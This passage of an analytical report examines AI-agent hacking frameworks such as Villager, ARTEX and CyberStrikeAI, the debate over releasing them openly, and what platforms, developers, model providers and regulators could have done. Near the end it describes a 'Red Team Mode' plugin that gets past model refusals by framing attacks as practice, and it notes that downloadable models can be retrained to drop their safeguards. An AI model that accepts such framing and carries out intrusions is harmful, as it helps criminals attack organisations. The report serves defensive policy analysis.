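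Switzerland and Italy issued warnings in late November. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reports the agency's first confirmed cases and says that the number of such agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. It gives ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples and doesn't mention Villager. The Hacker News' summary of the Swiss and Italian warnings also names CAIRN, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness, but not Villager. These lists are only examples, so they don't rule Villager out, but its absence suggests that it was not among the tools that most concerned the two agencies.

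The Swiss centre first said that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Three days later, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reported five attacks, three of them on infrastructure operators, of which two had succeeded. Neither version gives a usable success rate, because a failed attack by an AI agent can look like the automated scanning that every public server receives, and few organisations would think to report it.

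Italy's incident response team made the broader claim that the agents had combined minor weaknesses into complex attack chains and written malicious code on the spot to get past defences. Most attempts to chain flaws failed in the tests by Peng and colleagues, but real attackers can choose a stronger model than the DeepSeek model tested, and they need only one success among many targets. The agency's advice was fairly conventional. According to Sky TG24's *Cybersecurity, come proteggere le aziende dagli attacchi hacker AI* (2026), it issued six basic rules and urged the heads of companies and public bodies to clear their "technical debt", meaning old systems and postponed repairs.

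### Was Straiker's forecast right?

Straiker was early and right about this type of tool. It said in September 2025 that free, AI-driven testing software could pass into criminal use, and by the end of 2026 the FBI, Microsoft, Google and two European governments had all described this happening. But the change came later than Straiker implied. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that most AI-enabled activity in the first half of 2026 added to attackers' existing methods without replacing them. In December, people were still choosing the targets and supervising the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of a newer FBI notice.

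The forecast hasn't come true for Villager so far. Strictly speaking, it can't be wrong, because it describes a "realistic risk" without giving a probability or a date. Cobalt Strike took most of a decade to become a standard criminal tool, so it may be too early to judge, but that argument is weaker because CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX needed only months.

We can only guess why they overtook Villager. They came out when better models were available, and Villager's reliance on Cyberspike's server for its Kali tools may have deterred users who wanted to conceal their activity. They also had a more visible following. CyberStrikeAI had 7,400 stars on GitHub, where users mark projects they like, and 1,300 forks, or copies that others can develop further, before its new owner withdrew it in November 2026. Villager had a download count, but most of those downloads may have been automated. Somebody may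 yet find Villager in an attack, but an attacker choosing a framework today has little reason to pick one that its author calls an experiment.

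## Should tools like Villager be released openly?

Security researchers have published free hacking tools for decades because they believe the tools help defenders more than attackers. This is harder to argue for a framework like Villager, in which a language model does much of the work that used to require a skilled attacker. Once such a tool is public, hardly anyone can take it back. The owners of CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX both withdrew their tools in autumn 2026, but other people kept distributing copies. So the developer's decision before the first release matters more than most of what anyone can do later.

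### The argument over open release

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open code, is probably the most influential defender of publishing offensive tools. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub uses security software as a precedent for deepfake tools. It argues that researchers gain "enormous value" from reading the source code of programs that generate exploits, because this helps them detect malware and develop countermeasures.

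Open tools also help the many organisations that can't afford regular professional tests, since they can test themselves with Villager for free. In December 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised that AI attack frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar vulnerabilities, only faster and on a larger scale (Otto, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, 2026). If so, an organisation that runs one against its own network should find many of the weaknesses an attacker would. Adkins and colleagues think AI could make the search for vulnerabilities accessible to more people, as the program IDA Pro did for reverse engineering, the once laborious job of working out how software functions without its source code.

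The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes a broader case for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). Saxe is writing about AI models, not the frameworks built on them, but most of the reasoning applies to the frameworks too. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, so Saxe expects AI to help defenders more than attackers.

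David Shipley of Beauceron Security called the public release of CyberStrikeAI "irresponsible". CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* quotes Shipley comparing the change from earlier hacking tools to going "from muskets to AK-47s". Shipley doesn't object to open hacking tools in general and says ethical hackers could use the earlier ones responsibly. Shipley also expects "knee-jerk reactions" from lawmakers to harm good-faith research.

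Bruce Schneier, one of Adkins's co-authors, argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that long training usually teaches professional ethics along with the skill, which is one reason murderous doctors are rare. Software that supplies the ability without the training removes that check, which is why automation might make such a difference.

Saxe's point about skilled teams doesn't address Shipley and Schneier's worry, which is about everyone else. Saxe also points out that AI tools for deceiving people had existed for years without transforming crime. That was a fair observation when Saxe made it in July 2026, but ARTEX came out the same month, and the attacks of the following autumn make it much less reassuring.

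However, the frameworks still require some skill. Ian Gray of the threat intelligence company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals are still working out how to run them. On Russian-language forums, people ask for tutors, offer to work for free to learn, and look for uncensored models. Gray expects the bigger change to come if someone sells one as a hosted service, as ransomware gangs did with their software.

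Open release probably makes little difference to attackers who can build their own tools, but a good deal to the rest. Some certainly can build their own. In August 2025, before CyberStrikeAI or ARTEX existed, Anthropic reported disrupting a criminal who had used Claude to break into networks, steal data and decide how much money to demand. Tests by Peng and colleagues also suggest that a plain coding agent can do better than most specialised frameworks. But someone who needs a tutor to run a finished framework, as in these forum posts, is unlikely to build one.

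The benefit to defenders has limits. A free tool can find a flaw, but somebody still has to fix it, and a hospital with two IT staff may not get round to it. Detection is also harder than GitHub's argument suggests. Public code does help. For example, every build of ARTEX has the same browser icon, which lets researchers count its control panels. Jungco's *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (2026) also reports that researchers have found security flaws in ARTEX itself. But ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so a victim has no copy to find. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds and saw agents replace blocked internet addresses within minutes. Patterns of behaviour, such as login attempts spaced exactly one second apart, last longer than addresses.

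Good figures on how often attackers adopt public tools are scarce. CISA's guide names five AI frameworks that attackers have adopted: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. Without a matching list of the frameworks attackers ignored, we can't calculate an adoption rate. The five also differ greatly in reach. ARTEX is the newest and by far the most widely deployed, according to data from the security company Intezer. If most releases do little harm and a few do a great deal, the lack of known attacks with Villager is weak evidence that releasing the next framework would be safe.

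### What happened when owners withdrew their tools

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, announced on 30 September 2026 that it had acquired CyberStrikeAI. ThreatBook's *News Releases* show that it launched a commercial penetration-testing product, RedAgents, on 16 October and discontinued the open version of CyberStrikeAI on 26 November. ThreatBook said it discontinued the open version because such tools were increasingly being used in attacks. It removed the project from GitHub and now offers a closed edition through RedAgents to "verified enterprises only".

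The explanation is plausible, but not the only possible one. Team Cymru had linked CyberStrikeAI to an attacker's server months before the acquisition, yet ThreatBook still left the free version up for eight weeks. Withdrawing it also removed a free competitor to ThreatBook's paid product.

By then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks. The Hacker News found independent copies still online four days after the announcement, and ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of any they found. It is too early to tell whether attackers are using CyberStrikeAI less.

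ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, removed the tool from GitHub on 8 October and said that the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent", as Cox reported in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026). But an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks, and several people were still distributing ARTEX, according to Cox's *I’m not going to remove the repository* (2026). The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports Intezer's finding that about 90% of the 8,427 control panels seen since June first appeared after the removal.

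ARTEX was already spreading fast when Autumn-27 removed it. About 830 panels had appeared before 8 October, and most of them must date from September and the first week of October, because fewer than ten a week were appearing in August. News of the attacks probably attracted many of the later users. The removal clearly failed to stop the spread, but the figures don't show that it backfired, and nobody can say how far ARTEX would have spread without it.

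Withdrawal might have worked better for Villager. It had no comparable following, and Cyberspike could also have switched off the server that supplies Villager's Kali tools, which might have deterred casual users.

### What PyPI could have done

PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks", for instance to deliver malicious programs. It adds that "this includes dual-use content" and that PyPI is mainly for installing and running code, not for research. This wording could mean that PyPI doesn't accept dual-use hacking tools at all, or only that a claim of legitimate use doesn't excuse a package that directly supports an attack.

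PyPI adapted the policy from GitHub's, and comparing the two supports the stricter reading. In *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub explicitly allows dual-use content and says that publishing it has educational value and benefits security researchers overall. PyPI appears to have deliberately reversed that sentence. (GitHub itself describes npm, its JavaScript package repository, as a place for installing code, not for research.) In practice PyPI seems more lenient, since it has long hosted Impacket, a networking toolkit popular with both penetration testers and intruders.

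On the strict reading, PyPI could have removed Villager on the day it appeared. Any logged-in user can report a package with a button that PyPI announced in *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024). Yet Villager was still there in May 2026, eight months after Straiker's report, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone reported it to PyPI or PyPI reviewed it. Removal would have ended the easiest way to install Villager, with little inconvenience to legitimate testers. But Cyberspike already had a server for distributing software, so it could have offered the package there.

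GitHub would have had less reason to act. It restricts dual-use content only in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", when attackers use GitHub itself to deliver malware during an ongoing campaign. Even then, it usually just requires users to log in. An attacker running ARTEX doesn't need GitHub once the software is installed, so the rule hardly applies, which may be why so many copies stayed up. GitHub adopted this approach in 2021 after a public consultation, before AI attack frameworks of this kind existed. Its stated aim was to encourage dual-use research (*Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, 2021).

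### What Cyberspike could have done

A developer has the most options before publishing a tool. The simplest is a warning or a licence that forbids illegal use. CyberStrikeAI's GitHub page carried a warning to use it only on systems people owned or had permission to test, but this didn't stop the attacks. Attackers who are already willing to break the law won't worry about a software licence. A restrictive licence can still help later by giving the owner legal grounds to act against unauthorised copies, as Fortra did with Cobalt Strike.

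Vetting customers is a stronger measure, although criminals got around it by using cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Cyberspike could have kept its PyPI release and still done something similar by requiring users to register before downloading the Kali tools from its server. Registration would have inconvenienced honest testers only slightly.

Cyberspike could also have released Villager in stages, first to a few security companies and only later to the public. The delay would give defenders time to write detections, but this would help less with Villager than with ordinary malware, because a target mostly sees scans from standard Kali tools. The early users could still have measured Villager's capabilities. Cyberspike could then have released it with less worry about misuse if it turned out to be weak, or kept the code closed if it didn't.

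### What model providers could have done

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The Claude case from 2025 shows that these controls can work, though Anthropic stepped in only after the criminal had broken into networks. Saxe expects attackers to avoid hosted models because of these controls. Many do, but the attacker in the FortiGate campaign used Claude as well as DeepSeek.

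Operators can also easily get round refusals if they can pass off an attack as an exercise. Italy's cybersecurity agency described a "Red Team Mode" plugin for DeepSeek Harness, another agent framework, with built-in instructions for the model to treat hacking tasks as practice.

DeepSeek could have refused requests from Villager on its hosted service, but it had also made the model available to download, so Villager's users could run a copy themselves or find another company that did. AISI found DeepSeek's models well behind the leading ones at hacking. Schneier thinks that safeguards on hosted models will fail in the long run because downloadable models are "just as good", but that overstates their hacking ability. Safeguards that delay attackers by some months are still worth having if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

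The developer of a downloadable model can try to limit what it learns. Schneier doubts this can work, because finding a flaw takes the same knowledge whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Saxe adds that attackers can retrain a downloadable model to remove its safeguards and make it better at hacking.

### What export rules could have done

Governments control some exports of hacking software but largely exempt anything already public. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, has covered systems for creating and controlling "intrusion software" since 2013. It excludes software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may pass on freely. Villager is probably excluded because Cyberspike published it for anyone to download, and China isn't a member anyway. These controls restrict companies that sell closed tools more than those that give tools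 away, which is an odd incentive if the aim is to prevent misuse.

### Straiker's advice to defenders

Regalado and Rousseau end their summary with six recommendations, none of which mentions Villager. Besides the gateway for MCP traffic, they advise organisations to review the outside AI services they use, set rules for employees' use of AI, track how attackers are adopting it, prepare response plans for AI-driven attacks, and regularly test their own MCP-based applications.

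Most of this is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, and Straiker sells that kind of protection. Villager can attack an ordinary website whether or not its owner uses AI. The gateway is a particularly poor match because Villager's MCP messages normally pass between programs on the operator's side, where the victim's gateway can't inspect them. It might help if someone installed Villager inside the organisation, which Regalado and Rousseau say could happen on developers' computers and the automated systems that build software. A rule requiring approval for AI testing tools would be a sensible precaution there.

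The advice on response plans is the most useful, since it covers containing automated attacks quickly and preserving evidence. It applies equally well to ARTEX or whatever replaces it. CISA's guide, issued with Canada's cyber agency, puts more weight on long-standing measures and layered defences, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. That seems a better place for most organisations to start, because the FortiGate attacker got in through exposed management pages and weak passwords, and Straiker's six recommendations cover neither.
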